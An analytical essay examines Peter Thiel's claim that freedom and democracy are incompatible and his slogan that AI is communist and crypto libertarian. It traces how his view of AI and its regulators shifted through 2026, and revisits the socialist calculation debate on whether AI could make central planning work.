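# Peter Thiel on democracy, freedom and "AI is communist, crypto is libertarian"

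## What Thiel argued in 2009 about freedom and democracy

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, invested early in Facebook and backed Donald Trump in 2016. He calls himself a libertarian, meaning he believes the state should limit individual liberty and property as little as possible. He has argued at length and in his own name for exit, which means gaining freedom by leaving a political system instead of voting to change it. It is much less clear whether he also favors CEO-style rule, which means government by one executive who has the powers of a company head and does not answer to voters. People still disagree about this. When he received the Axel Springer Award in Berlin in 2026, as Neaman (2026) recounts in *Peter Thiel*, critics saw him as undermining liberal democracy and supporters saw him as a visionary.

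Most of the dispute stems from Thiel's statement that "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." It appeared in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), a short essay he wrote for Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### The steps of the essay

Thiel calls freedom a precondition for the highest good but never quite defines it. He says he stands against confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives and the belief that everyone must die. He writes that he still wants what he wanted as a teenager but has changed his mind about how to get it.

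Thiel's view changed through failure. As a Stanford student in the late 1980s, he started a newspaper to fight campus orthodoxy and helped to undo the university's speech codes, but later decided he had mostly reached people who already agreed with him. In Manhattan in the 1990s, he noticed that the smarter his peers were, the more pessimistic they were about free-market politics, because capitalism is unpopular with the public. In his account, government guarantees encouraged the excessive debt behind the 2008 financial crisis, and the government responded with more debt and more government. By 2009 he thought that educating the public about markets was futile.

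He then traces the decline back ninety years. The depression of 1920–21, he writes, was the last in America that did not bring massive government intervention. He describes it as sharp but short, followed by a boom, and calls the 1920s the last decade in which one could be optimistic about American politics. He argues that the vast growth in welfare recipients since 1920 and the extension of the vote to women, "two constituencies that are notoriously tough for libertarians", have made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron.

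Thiel sees no way to persuade the voters, so he wants to escape "politics in all its forms", including both totalitarian regimes and social democracy. He considers three places to go. Cyberspace already exists, and PayPal's founders had hoped to create a world currency there outside any government's control, but he admits that an escape into virtual worlds may be imaginary. He does not expect outer space to be ready before the second half of this century. Seasteading, the settlement of the oceans on floating platforms, is between the two in readiness. He thought it a realistic risk and was helping to pay for it. He ends by describing a "deadly race between politics and technology" and warns against assuming that technology will win.

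Thiel does not mention AI in the essay; he called it communist nine years later. He presents all the technology he does discuss as favorable to freedom. The essay also does not propose a ruler, a constitution or any form of government to replace the one he has given up on.

Readers at the time focused mostly on the sentence about women. Michael Lind, in Salon's *The right floats off to Neverland. No girls allowed!* (2009), took Thiel to be complaining that women can vote at all. The editor of the Cato Unbound issue replied in the Cato Institute's *Cato Unbound Update* that Thiel had described how women vote and had not asked to stop them, much as a Democrat might regret how white evangelicals vote, but granted that Thiel could have chosen his words more carefully. Thiel's own addendum of 1 May 2009, *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are*, calls it absurd to suggest that women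 will lose the vote or that this would solve anything. He writes that he wants no class of people disenfranchised, but has "little hope that voting will make things better." He retracts nothing about democracy and extends his complaint to voting in general.

Thiel's argument holds only if voters choose ever larger government, freedom means mainly economic freedom, and exit is possible.

### Do voters choose larger government?

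Thiel mostly asserts this, while his fellow contributors argue for it. Patri Friedman, who ran the Seasteading Institute, wrote the issue's lead essay, *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009). He cites surveys in which at most 16% of people hold libertarian beliefs, and argues that candidates who refuse to sell favors start with less money because campaigns are funded partly by promising them. Jason Sorens, founder of a project to move libertarians to New Hampshire, argues in *Leveraging Institutional Change* (2009) that small groups with a lot to gain organize better than the public that pays for their gains, and that voters have little reason to study policy. Friedman goes furthest in a later reply, *The Old View* (2009), where he calls democracy antithetical to economic freedom "in both theory and empirical evidence".

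He did not provide the evidence, and current data count against his claim. The *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ranks Singapore first with a score of 84.4. Nine democracies follow, from Switzerland at 83.7 to the Netherlands at 78.5. Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, is the only doubtful democracy in the top 22. The United States is 22nd with 72.8, just ahead of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, with 71.9.

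Canada's Fraser Institute ranks 165 countries on data for 2024. Randall (2026) reports in *Global economic freedom edges up, but pandemic damage lingers* that the top five are Hong Kong, Switzerland, Singapore, New Zealand and the United States. Near the bottom are Venezuela, Zimbabwe, Sudan, Libya, Myanmar and Iran, none of which is a functioning democracy. The two institutes place the United States seventeen ranks apart, so a single rank is not very reliable, but their rankings broadly agree.

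These are correlations, and wealth or honest courts might well produce both free markets and free elections. Income per person is $65,596 in Fraser's freest quarter of countries, against $9,552 in the least free quarter. But Thiel called freedom and democracy "incompatible", and about twenty lasting cases of the two existing together are more than enough to refute that claim.

A better defense of Thiel is that his standard for freedom is higher than this. Friedman gives the United States a 5 out of 10 for freedom and wants at least an 8, and Thiel says there are no truly free places left. But every autocracy fails that standard along with Switzerland, so it is odd to blame democracy in particular. Friedman conceded, in a follow-up that Cato Unbound collects in *About this Issue*, that structural reforms such as the fall of communism and the spread of democracy had done far more for liberty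 than minor policy changes.

A weaker claim holds up, which is that most voters want more government than libertarians do and elections tend to give it to them. An economist who criticized Friedman's essay at Econlib (2009) made roughly this point. Americans want to keep foreigners out and the French want a 35-hour week, and the law gives both what they want. Crises also lead to more government, as Thiel said of 2008. Fraser's researchers found that economic freedom fell during the pandemic, as governments regulated, spent and printed money, and has still not fully recovered. Voters also elected Trump, whom Thiel had once backed, and the researchers expect the American score to drop once they count 2025, the first year of his second term. Randall attributes the expected drop to tariffs.

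Voters have also sometimes chosen less government. Brian Doherty, a historian of the libertarian movement, lists lower taxes, the end of old trucking and airline regulations, and medical marijuana in *The Many Paths to Libertarianism* (2009). Sorens adds Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs in 1846, but this is a poor example because only a minority of British men and no women could vote for Parliament then. The end of the American military draft is a much better example. The law professor Ilya Somin cited it against Friedman, whose grandfather, the economist Milton Friedman, had campaigned to end the draft.

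The claim about 1920 is the weakest part of Thiel's argument. The Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationwide in August 1920, so women voted throughout the decade he admires and helped elect its presidents. The effect of their votes may have appeared only with the New Deal, but the Great Depression came before the New Deal and could also explain it. Thiel offers no figures to help decide between the two explanations.

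### Is freedom chiefly economic?

Thiel says that freedom and democracy are incompatible, but his argument is that capitalism and democracy are incompatible. That argument supports his claim only if freedom is mainly the freedom to own, trade and keep what one earns. To his credit, he treats freedom more broadly in his addendum, where he objects that the American government imprisons people for using mild drugs, practices torture and makes citizens bail out reckless financial companies. Only the last of these complaints is economic.

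However, the 1920s look much less free by that wider measure. The country had just banned alcohol, and the Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. Sorens, writing three days before Thiel, agreed that government's role in the economy had grown through the century, but he counted the end of segregation and the emancipation of women as immensely important advances in freedom. If those advances count, freedom did not decline steadily after 1920.

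Liberals go further and count political rights as part of freedom. Someone who has no say over the laws she must obey is subject to other people's discretion, however lightly they tax her. The vote also protects her other rights, because rulers who need votes have a reason to respect them. Thiel answers in the addendum that politics means interfering with other people's lives without their consent. On that view, a vote is a small share of power over one's neighbors, and a person who loses it is no less free.

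This is the real disagreement, and I<br>

(Correction: the unfinished line above is a slip and should be deleted. The paragraph reads as follows.)

The main disagreement depends on whether government can shrink to almost nothing. If it can, Thiel has a case. But if some government will keep making rules regardless, people who give up the vote lose a check on its power. One vote almost never decides an election, so it is worth little to the person who casts it, but this doesn't help Thiel's case because universal suffrage could still be worth a lot to everyone together.

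Friedman thought Hong Kong's name alone was worth millions of words of academic argument for free markets, and Fraser still ranks it first for economic freedom. But its courts have jailed opposition politicians under the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020. Cato and Fraser treat economic freedom as only one part of freedom. Their joint Human Freedom Index, which Fraser describes in *New ranking shows freedom has declined for almost 90% of the world's* (2025), uses 87 indicators and covers expression, assembly and movement as well as sound money. The Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2026), which cover 171 countries over thirty years, score political and economic freedom separately. Political freedom is still falling across much of the world, while economic freedom is higher than it was in the 1990s. Because the two can move in different directions, a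 high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

### Can anyone leave?

Friedman treats government as an industry in which countries sell services to citizens and each has a monopoly on its own territory. All the land is taken, so a newcomer has to win a war, an election or a revolution, and customers find it hard to switch. He argues that such an industry will exploit its customers. Floating platforms would make it cheaper to start a country and easier to leave one, because residents could detach their buildings and float them elsewhere.

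First Things' *Putting Libertarians Out to Sea* (2011) reported a goal of tens of millions of residents by 2050, but the Seasteading Institute had only two part-time paid employees besides Friedman, according to Reason's *20,000 Nations Above the Sea*. There is no sovereign floating city on the high seas today.

Thiel could reply that his argument requires less than that. In an interview with Tim Cavanaugh, *'We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment'* (2011), he said that being able to opt out would improve politics even if few people wanted to live on platforms at sea. He said California would be in a worse state if people could not leave it. This seems right, but it only supports letting people move elsewhere, which they can already do without such platforms.

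The case for wholly new places is weaker. Doherty found that even among seasteading's keenest followers, few firmly intended to live on an early seastead. Sorens pointed out that modern growth tends to happen in cities of a million or more, and that libertarians could already escape most coercion by moving to the Alaskan interior but do not. He was also skeptical of cyberspace, arguing that the facts had refuted the many people who believed in the 1990s that internet privacy and global finance would force governments to shrink. Thiel partly agreed. When Cavanaugh asked whether PayPal's history meant that there was no escape from the government and the dollar, Thiel answered that it was not easy.

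Existing states might also intervene. Somin warned that governments could use a treaty clause to justify suppressing a libertarian state at sea. Friedman replied that the United States intervenes only over a short list of offenses, including weapons research, harboring terrorists, exporting drugs and anonymous banking, and that a seastead could ban those. But PayPal's founders had wanted something close to anonymous banking, so a seastead that banned it would give up one of the freedoms Thiel most wanted seasteads to provide.

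In a direct reply to Thiel, Doherty made the general point that a small free enclave survives only if enough outsiders are willing to leave it alone, and somebody has to persuade them. Exit therefore depends on the persuasion that Thiel had written off.

### How near does he come to one-person rule?

Thiel's 2009 essay does not come very near to endorsing rule by one person. He writes that the fate of the world may depend on a single person, but that person builds "the machinery of freedom" and governs nobody. However, Thiel does not say who would run a seastead. Sorens took up that question in *Free Societies Are Neither Popular nor Disciplined* (2009). He argued that the organizers would have to forbid some things, such as open drug production, to keep larger states from intervening, and that the first settlers would be the people least likely to obey. The organizers would therefore want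 to avoid internal democracy. Lind noted that founders of microstates tend to crown themselves, as Prince Roy of Sealand did on an abandoned fort in the North Sea.

In 2012, Thiel taught a Stanford course on start-ups that included a lecture titled "Founder as Victim, Founder as God". *Masters and Commander*, Magzter's profile of his student Blake Masters, quotes Thiel as saying in that lecture, "A startup is basically structured as a monarchy." He added that people avoid the word because anything other than democracy makes them uncomfortable. Masters (2012) recorded the course in his notes, *Peter Thiel's CS183*, and warns that any errors are his own.

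The political theorist Carla Ibled interprets this broadly, arguing in *'Founder as Victim, Founder as God'* (2025) that Thiel and Elon Musk present the founder as the ideal ruler of a post-democratic order. Her reading is partly psychoanalytic, and she admits that it is difficult to tell whether the two men believe what they promote. The quoted words, however, describe companies, which employees and customers can leave, whereas most people cannot easily leave a state. Thiel told Cavanaugh that the freedom to leave is among the most fundamental. Someone who holds that view could accept a monarch over volunteers and still object to one over everybody else.

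Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, proposes that countries should be run as much like businesses as possible. In a 2008 book quoted by the newsletter Accelerationist, he imagines that a world without the revolutions of the last four centuries would have been happier, wealthier and freer. Thiel backed Yarvin's software company, Tlon. Critics put a lot of weight on such ties. Jacobin's *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy* (2025), for example, finds a program of authoritarian control in Thiel's investments and political bets. The Tlon investment suggests that Thiel took Yarvin seriously, but it is weak evidence that Thiel wants a king, since investors fund plenty of founders whose politics they do not share.

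Yarvin's proposal also removes the one thing even disenchanted libertarians like about elections, which is that voters can throw out incumbents peacefully. A May 2009 Econlib post acknowledged this benefit while defending open disenchantment with voting. A chief executive who answers to no voters can stay until someone removes him by other means.

In the same Stanford course, Thiel gave his own reason for doubting that a company's structure would suit a country. According to the *Notes Essays* that harperreed reposted, he explained in the first class that coordination gets harder as an organization grows, and that start-ups can get things done because they are small. He described totalitarian government as the extreme case, an organization that has absorbed everything outside itself, and said that "central planning doesn't work." Computers would not make it work, he said, because nobody has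 all the information and nobody would know what to do with it.

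## What Thiel meant by "AI is communist", and what he says now

Thiel dismissed the idea that computers could rescue central planning, in which a single authority sets production and prices. Six years later, at another Stanford event, he suggested that AI might help planners somewhat.

Thiel made the remark in a public debate at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, on 31 January 2018. The historian Niall Ferguson moderated. Thiel's opponent was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who had worked with him at PayPal. Hoffman had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, while Thiel backed Trump. The two were old friends who had met in a philosophy class, according to The Stanford Daily's *Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman talk political progressiveness, inequality in Silicon Valley* (2018).

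### The exchange with Hoffman

Accounts differ on what Ferguson asked. Stanford's own report places Thiel's slogan after a question about authoritarian regimes that use technology to clamp down on freedom. In crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, Ferguson asks whether politics will remain divided between left and right or split along some new line, such as authoritarian against democratic or establishment against populist. Thiel replied that technologies do not fit neatly into such divisions and that predicting them is a "treacherous business", but that he was curious about the contest between centralization and decentralization. This reply fits the question in the crypto.news account better. Centralization here means the movement of information, decisions or force toward one authority, whether a state or a company.

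The slogan varies by only a word between reports. The technology site CTOvision has the longest version, in which Thiel says "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing" and then offers "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" as a more ideological way to frame the same thing. CTOvision also credits Thiel with a remark that both Stanford reports attribute to Hoffman, so its account is not fully reliable. But if the longer version is accurate, Thiel first used "communist" as a colorful word for "centralizing".

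A cryptocurrency has no central operator because many computers, whose owners may be strangers, each keep a copy of the payment record and add to it only under shared rules. Spending someone's coins requires their private key, a secret number. Users who dislike a change in the rules can split off a rival currency, as Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin. AI in 2018 looked like the opposite because it depended on huge collections of data, and crypto.news gives Google as the obvious example of a company large enough to have them.

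Thiel compared this with the Soviet Union and Maoist China, which had tried to run whole economies from the center. Crypto.news paraphrases him as saying that a clever enough AI could help such a state predict the yield of a potato crop from very far away. Planners had always lacked local knowledge, meaning what those on the spot know about particular people, places and moments. The potato example suggests that AI could collect some of it for them. Thiel added that the Chinese Communist Party "hates crypto and loves AI".

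Hoffman mostly agreed but offered another metaphor, in which crypto is anarchy and AI is the rule of law. He accepted Thiel's view of which way each technology leans but disputed whether that was bad. He has a point, because if nobody governs a currency, a user who is robbed has nobody to complain to, and a system that applies the same rules to everyone can protect people as well as control them. But the rule of law also means that the law binds the rulers. Hoffman's metaphor doesn't cover a government that answers to no court and can use AI to enforce its rules on everybody else.

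The Stanford Daily reported that when the discussion turned to fake news that same evening in 2018, Thiel argued that information systems were much too decentralized for anyone to check them for reliable sources. He therefore did not think that everything digital was centralizing.

### From potatoes to face recognition

Thiel put the slogan in historical context in October 2019 at COSM, a technology conference hosted by the writer George Gilder. He said that in 1969 people expected a few large computers to run everything, and that by 1999 they expected the internet to break everything up into a libertarian or even anarchic world. By 2019, he said, they again expected centralization, this time by Google and "Google-like governments". He bet that the trend would slowly reverse again, toward decentralization and privacy, according to the transcript in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*.

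By this account, the experts had been wrong twice, which is a reason to doubt the third forecast too. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone can judge a technology's politics from its early years, as Thiel tried to do with the slogan.

At COSM, Thiel called AI communist because it is centralized and because "the computer knows more about you, than you know about yourself". The slogan was also a criticism of Silicon Valley, which he thought was "way too enamored of AI", partly because AI suited its left-wing politics. He complained that people were happy to call crypto libertarian but nobody would call AI communist.

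A month later he gave the Wriston Lecture in New York, where he described AI as big data, centralized databases and surveillance, and compared it to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in Tolkien's novels. The first questioner asked why AI was communist, and his answer, transcribed in the Manhattan Institute's *2019 Wriston Lecture* (2019), is the most careful explanation he has given. He said "AI" could mean almost anything, but the applications people talked about used large amounts of data to monitor people. In the calculation debate, which began in 1920, Austrian economists had argued that a planner could not allocate goods rationally without market prices. Thiel said that AI, taken to its limit, "maybe" solves the problems they raised and might then let communism work, though perhaps less as an economic theory than as a political one.

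This is a much weaker claim than the one about potatoes. Forecasting harvests improves a planned economy, but a party that knows more about its citizens than they know about themselves has a firmer grip on power whether or not the economy improves.

Thiel went further in the same direction in January 2020, in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in front of the Mont Pelerin Society, a club of free-market thinkers. The host, Peter Robinson, read a line from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought it comic to suppose that a planning authority could ever have the information to run an economy, and asked whether AI would prove Hayek wrong. Thiel would not say yes. He called the talk about AI "somewhat exaggerated" and said China might get by on copying the West, perhaps reaching half its standard of living. Then he described a hybrid in which farmers sell their cabbages at market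 while face recognition software tracks everyone, and said it might last "longer than we'd like". He said China's leaders had learned to get rid of the Marxism and keep the Leninism.

By 2020, Thiel was using "communist" to mean one-party control aided by AI surveillance, with or without a planned economy. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require AI to outperform markets. It is also less surprising, since any dictatorship, even an anti-communist one, would like to know where its opponents are. "Totalitarian", which Thiel also used at COSM, would be the more accurate word.

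Thiel's favorite evidence is that China loves AI and hates crypto. The contrast is more informative than the love of AI, which shows little by itself because communist governments have also embraced railways and electricity. A ruling party that welcomes one new technology and fights another probably expects the first to strengthen its control and the second to weaken it. But the party could be mistaken, and other governments may want AI for quite different reasons.

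### Can a technology lean?

Thiel has repeatedly denied that technology determines the future. His 2009 essay warned against thinking that technology has a will of its own and would guarantee freedom. At COSM he said that technology is about people and choices, and he rejected what he called "Marxist historicism". But calling AI communist sounds very much like saying that its political effects are already determined.

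Thiel discussed this with the radio host Hugh Hewitt in *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (Hewitt, 2023). He said technology is in some ways neutral, because it is always a question of how humans will use it. But he said a technology can also have a "valance" (the transcript's spelling). He gave crypto a libertarian valence and AI a communist one, describing AI as "a sort of centralizing, controlling technology". So a valence is a lean toward one kind of politics that people can still resist.

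This is consistent with Thiel's view in 2009, because a technology can make an outcome more likely without forcing anyone to choose it. In 2009, though, he feared that people would trust technology to free them without any effort of their own, while in 2023 he feared that one powerful technology would make control the easier option. He told Hewitt that China had had AI for a decade and that "technology has overrun the country", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human beings remain in charge.

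Valence can explain any outcome. Someone who believes in it can attribute a dictatorship's use of AI to watch people to the valence, and a free country's use of AI to spread knowledge to human agency. The idea isn't worth much without a prediction. A fair one is that, among countries with similar politics, those that adopt more AI should end up with more information and decisions concentrated in fewer authorities.

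Thiel's own examples suggest that whether a technology centralizes or decentralizes depends on details of design and law. Electronic money looked decentralizing when he started PayPal, he recalled at COSM, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Patriot Act it let regulators follow payments more precisely than before. He also described an electronic currency backed by gold, with servers in Iceland, Dubai and one or two other places. It seemed decentralized, but a company was behind it, and it shut down after the American government prosecuted the people involved. Bitcoin was different because there was nobody to prosecute, and Thiel suspects that its creator, known only as Satoshi, stays anonymous for this reason.

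By that test, an AI system's political leaning depends on whether a government could pressure someone who runs it. A government could pressure a company that hosts a chatbot on its own computers. It may have no one to pressure over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because copies stay in circulation even if the developer closes. "AI" may be too broad a term to have a single political leaning, as "electronic money" turned out to be.

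### Where he now sees the danger

Since 2025 Thiel has talked less about how AI will affect freedom and more about how its regulators will. He has done so in a series of lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver in Christian theology who opposes Christ at the end of history. He began the series in San Francisco in the fall of 2025 and continued it in Paris and Rome in early 2026. He gave the latest talks privately in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026, and Politico obtained recordings.

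Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports from those recordings that Thiel's Antichrist halts technological progress and promotes a "one world government". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the figure as a regulator of technology and climate. *EA as Antichrist* is a summary on the forum of the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. It reports that Thiel expects a ruler who promises peace and safety and delivers a stagnant global state. Thiel also thinks AI is the only promising way out of stagnation, so in his view whoever restrains AI in the name of safety brings that state closer.

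In Nashville he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity, and said effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI. He had also criticized the pope earlier, at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel said Leo's call for AI regulation made the pope inadvertently a "Chinese communist agent". Thiel argued that the pope has influence in the West but none in China, so his encyclical asking the world to "disarm" AI could slow only the West in the race. *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV* (CNN Chile, 2026) reports that the audience laughed.

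Together, these remarks make a better argument than either does alone. If only the West regulates AI, China will take the lead, but regulating it everywhere would require an authority with power over everyone. To enforce its rules, that authority would have to monitor the world's computers. People who want AI regulated must then choose between a policy that is useless and one that is frightening.

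But there are other choices. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, without a world government to enforce the agreement. An AI treaty would be harder to check than a ban on explosions, so Thiel's worry about monitoring is reasonable, but limited. A national law that makes companies report accidents is far from either surrender to China or a global state.

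The heads of the leading AI companies are also hard to describe as agents of stagnation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Tuddenham notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Thiel could answer that a slowdown arranged among the leaders would keep newcomers out, which would be another form of centralization. That objection is more practical than one based on the Antichrist, and probably stronger.

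At Aspen, Thiel also criticized the European Union. On a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who defended democratic institutions, he said that the Union is "the rule of law" and called it "a bad AI", a bureaucratic system that turns citizens into the background characters of a video game. These quotes are translated from CNN Chile's Spanish, so his English may have differed slightly. Hoffman had told him in 2018, as praise, that AI was the rule of law, and eight years later Thiel made the same connection as an insult. He seems to dislike rule by procedure in both, because nobody in particular decides anything.

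That would also explain why he reportedly defended a strong American presidency against a "tyrannical government of lawyers". CNN Chile gives this only one line, which is too little to infer a theory of government from. Strengthening the presidency would move decisions toward one person, which is an odd thing for an opponent of centralization to want. But a president faces voters and term limits, so the remark doesn't amount to endorsing CEO-style rule.

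### Reversal or extension?

Thiel appears to have reversed himself. In 2019 he described AI as communist and thought Silicon Valley liked it too much. In 2026 he sees AI as the way out of stagnation, and describes a man who wants to slow it down as an agent of the Chinese communists. Someone who had heard only the COSM talk would have expected Thiel to welcome a pope who was wary of AI.

One reason to think Thiel's views haven't changed is that he never asked for AI to be regulated. At COSM he proposed more decentralized technology as the remedy, and he was already warning against replacing large American companies with something worse. His worry about stagnation is just as old. At the 2018 debate he traced political polarization to the economic slowdown that began in the late 1960s, because "when the pie is not growing, everything becomes zero-sum", as Stanford quotes him. At Aspen he gave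 Fukuyama much the same explanation for why politics had gone mad. In an interview with The Spectator, he again named the "totalitarian CCP surveillance state" as one of three bad futures that Europe could end up with.

Thiel still believes that AI can concentrate power. At Aspen he accused Anthropic, without offering evidence, of planning to rig the 2028 election for the Democrats, according to CNN Chile. *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig* (Kew, 2026), written for the partisan site Gateway Pundit, gives a milder version, in which Anthropic is winning the AI race and could use its models to rig the election. Anthropic referred reporters to a blog post on election integrity and political bias. The accusation is little evidence about Anthropic, but a person who makes it must think that AI could give one company enormous power over a country.

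Thiel's current view is better read as an extension of his earlier one. He still fears a single authority with power over everyone. In 2019 he thought this would most likely be a state or company with too much AI, but he now thinks it is more likely to be a regulator that restricts AI too much.

However, if AI leans toward centralization and nobody restrains it, it will probably centralize, and Thiel has not explained why that would turn out well in America. Competition might prevent centralization, or crypto might balance it, as he hoped in 2019, but his accusation against Anthropic suggests that he isn't confident of either.

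### The Palantir objection

At the Wriston Lecture, Thiel defined the AI that worried him as the use of large data to monitor people. The Manhattan Institute's chairman had introduced him that evening as a co-founder of Palantir, which sells governments software for combining and searching their data. Critics can fairly say that he sells what he warns against. Tuddenham reports a related complaint about Thiel's Antichrist lectures, that the Antichrist he describes looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses.

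Self-interest can't explain everything Thiel has said, since calling AI totalitarian in 2019 was bad publicity for Palantir, and for Facebook, where he sat on the board. But his later turn against regulators does suit his investments, so it deserves closer scrutiny than his earlier warnings.

Thiel's direct answer at Aspen was about character. According to Kew, he denied that Palantir belongs to a "deep state", called its leaders "loyal-dissident-type people" and said that neither he nor the chief executive, Alex Karp, holds a security clearance. This hardly helps, because the customers run the software and will still have it after those leaders retire. Palantir has argued more convincingly over the years that it sells tools and does not collect or own the data, which separates it from Google. But an agency that can now search ten of its databases as one has centralized its information, regardless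 of who owns the files.

His best reply comes from COSM, where Gilder asked him about the antitrust campaign against the big technology companies. Thiel disclosed his seat on Facebook's board and conceded that some of the criticism was justified. He then said that the practical alternative to Silicon Valley was probably Chinese companies controlled by the Communist Party, rather than "crypto anarchist decentralization". Those companies, he said, would be bigger, more centralized and "literally communist". He was defending large consumer companies and did not mention Palantir, but the argument applies to Palantir too. If powerful states are going to have this technology anyway, it is better that free countries have the best version, and someone has to build it for them.

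This argument is persuasive for armies and intelligence services, since they face rivals who will not hold back. Someone who believes technologies have a political valence can consistently arm his own side with a dangerous one. The argument is much weaker for police, tax and immigration offices at home. A city that decides not to link its police records to its other files gives China no advantage. If AI does lean toward control, democracies that adopt it to keep up with China have the most reason to limit its use on their own citizens. Those limits would require some of the regulation that Thiel now warns against.

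## Theory: could AI make centralized rule work better?

Thiel's slogan contains an economic claim, that AI could let a central authority plan production, and a political claim, that AI could let that authority control people. He drew this distinction himself in the Wriston Lecture, and the two claims need separate tests.

### The calculation debate

The economic claim reopens a dispute that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he accepted that citizens of a socialist state could use money and trade consumer goods. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials would learn something about what people wanted. Officials could also decide that they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil.

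Planners run into trouble when they choose how to produce things. Suppose they can generate electricity either from a river or by expanding a coal mine. Each option uses steel, machines and labor that could do something else, and planners need prices to compare the two. But the state owns all the steel and machines, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no market price. Mises concluded that planners could never tell whether they were wasting these resources.

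The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would raise a price whenever goods ran short and lower it whenever they piled up.

Friedrich Hayek then moved the argument from prices to knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty. Statistics can't carry this local knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices work better because they pass on so little information. If a source of tin dries up, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without learning why.

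Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He now answered Hayek with "so what's the trouble?", arguing that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computer, slow and prone to slumps. But he conceded that some economic problems would be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against real shoppers.

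### How long would a plan take?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how much computing Lange's idea would need. In its simplest form, a plan is a list of quantities to choose, a list of limits such as the available steel and labor, and a goal to maximize. With *n* quantities, *m* limits and a permitted error of ε, the best methods Shalizi knew needed a number of steps proportional to

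(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*^2 × log(1/ε).

If the limits grow in step with the quantities, the work grows as *n*^3.5. Doubling the number of goods then multiplies the work by 2^3.5, or about 11.

Shalizi starts from 12 million products, an estimate for the Soviet Union in 1983. Commercial software could handle that many quantities in a few minutes, but he generously assumes one second. A coat in Smolensk is no use to a shopper in Moscow, however, so the planner has to treat each product in each place as a separate quantity. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and computing the plan would take about a thousand years.

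Newer algorithms lower the exponent to about 2.4, at least in theory. The table compares the two exponents, assuming in both cases that the computer needs one second for the original 12 million products.

| Work grows as | Doubling the goods multiplies the work by | Time with 1,000 places | Time with 1 million places |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*^3.5 | about 11 | about 1,000 years | about 30 trillion years |
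| *n*^2.4 | about 5 | about 6 months | about 8 million years |

So the thousand-year figure is no longer a good reason to think that computers can't plan an economy. But adding detail to the plan quickly cancels the gain in speed. Even a computer a million times faster would need eight years for the plan with a million places, and goods that spoil also need a separate entry for each date.

The obvious shortcuts don't help much. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the permitted error affects the computing time only logarithmically. Calculating just the prices, and letting people trade at them, takes as long as calculating the whole plan. The planners could also split the economy into parts and give each part its own computer, which would trade with the others. That would be fast enough, but Shalizi points out that each computer would then be much like a firm, and the planners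 would have recreated the market.

Fixed costs make planning harder to compute. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it is nearly empty, and no general method can quickly find the best plan when such costs are common. But these estimates are all for the hardest cases, and a real economy might be easier to plan. Limited computing power is therefore an obstacle to planning, but it is the one technology is most likely to reduce.

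### What faster computers leave out

Somebody still has to decide what the plan should achieve. Making more towels eventually means making fewer diapers. A firm can choose between them by comparing profits, but a planned economy can't, because the state sets the prices that determine profit. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who developed this kind of planning, avoided this problem by assuming fixed proportions, such as three diapers for every towel, but somebody has to choose those proportions.

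Democracy doesn't solve this, because no voter can read a plan with billions of entries. If people vote on a summary, officials fill in the details according to their own preferences. A dictator doesn't solve it either because, as Shalizi argues, one person has no real preferences about most of the goods in the economy.

Planners also need people to tell them the truth. A factory manager who expects a production target has an incentive to understate what the factory can make. There is no good mathematical way to correct for this, so a faster computer would still get the wrong answer.

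AI might do better than a calculator here, because it can infer what people want from what they do. But the most useful evidence comes from people spending their own money at real prices, and a state that abolished markets would lose that evidence. In 1920, Mises thought a new socialist economy might run for a time on habits left over from the market, until conditions changed and the habits no longer fit. An AI model trained on old sales records would also become outdated as conditions changed.

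### Can AI collect local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the best case against Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns local knowledge into data that a central office can own, and lets that office process much more data at once. For example, Walmart's headquarters can now learn from checkout data which customers like peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive.

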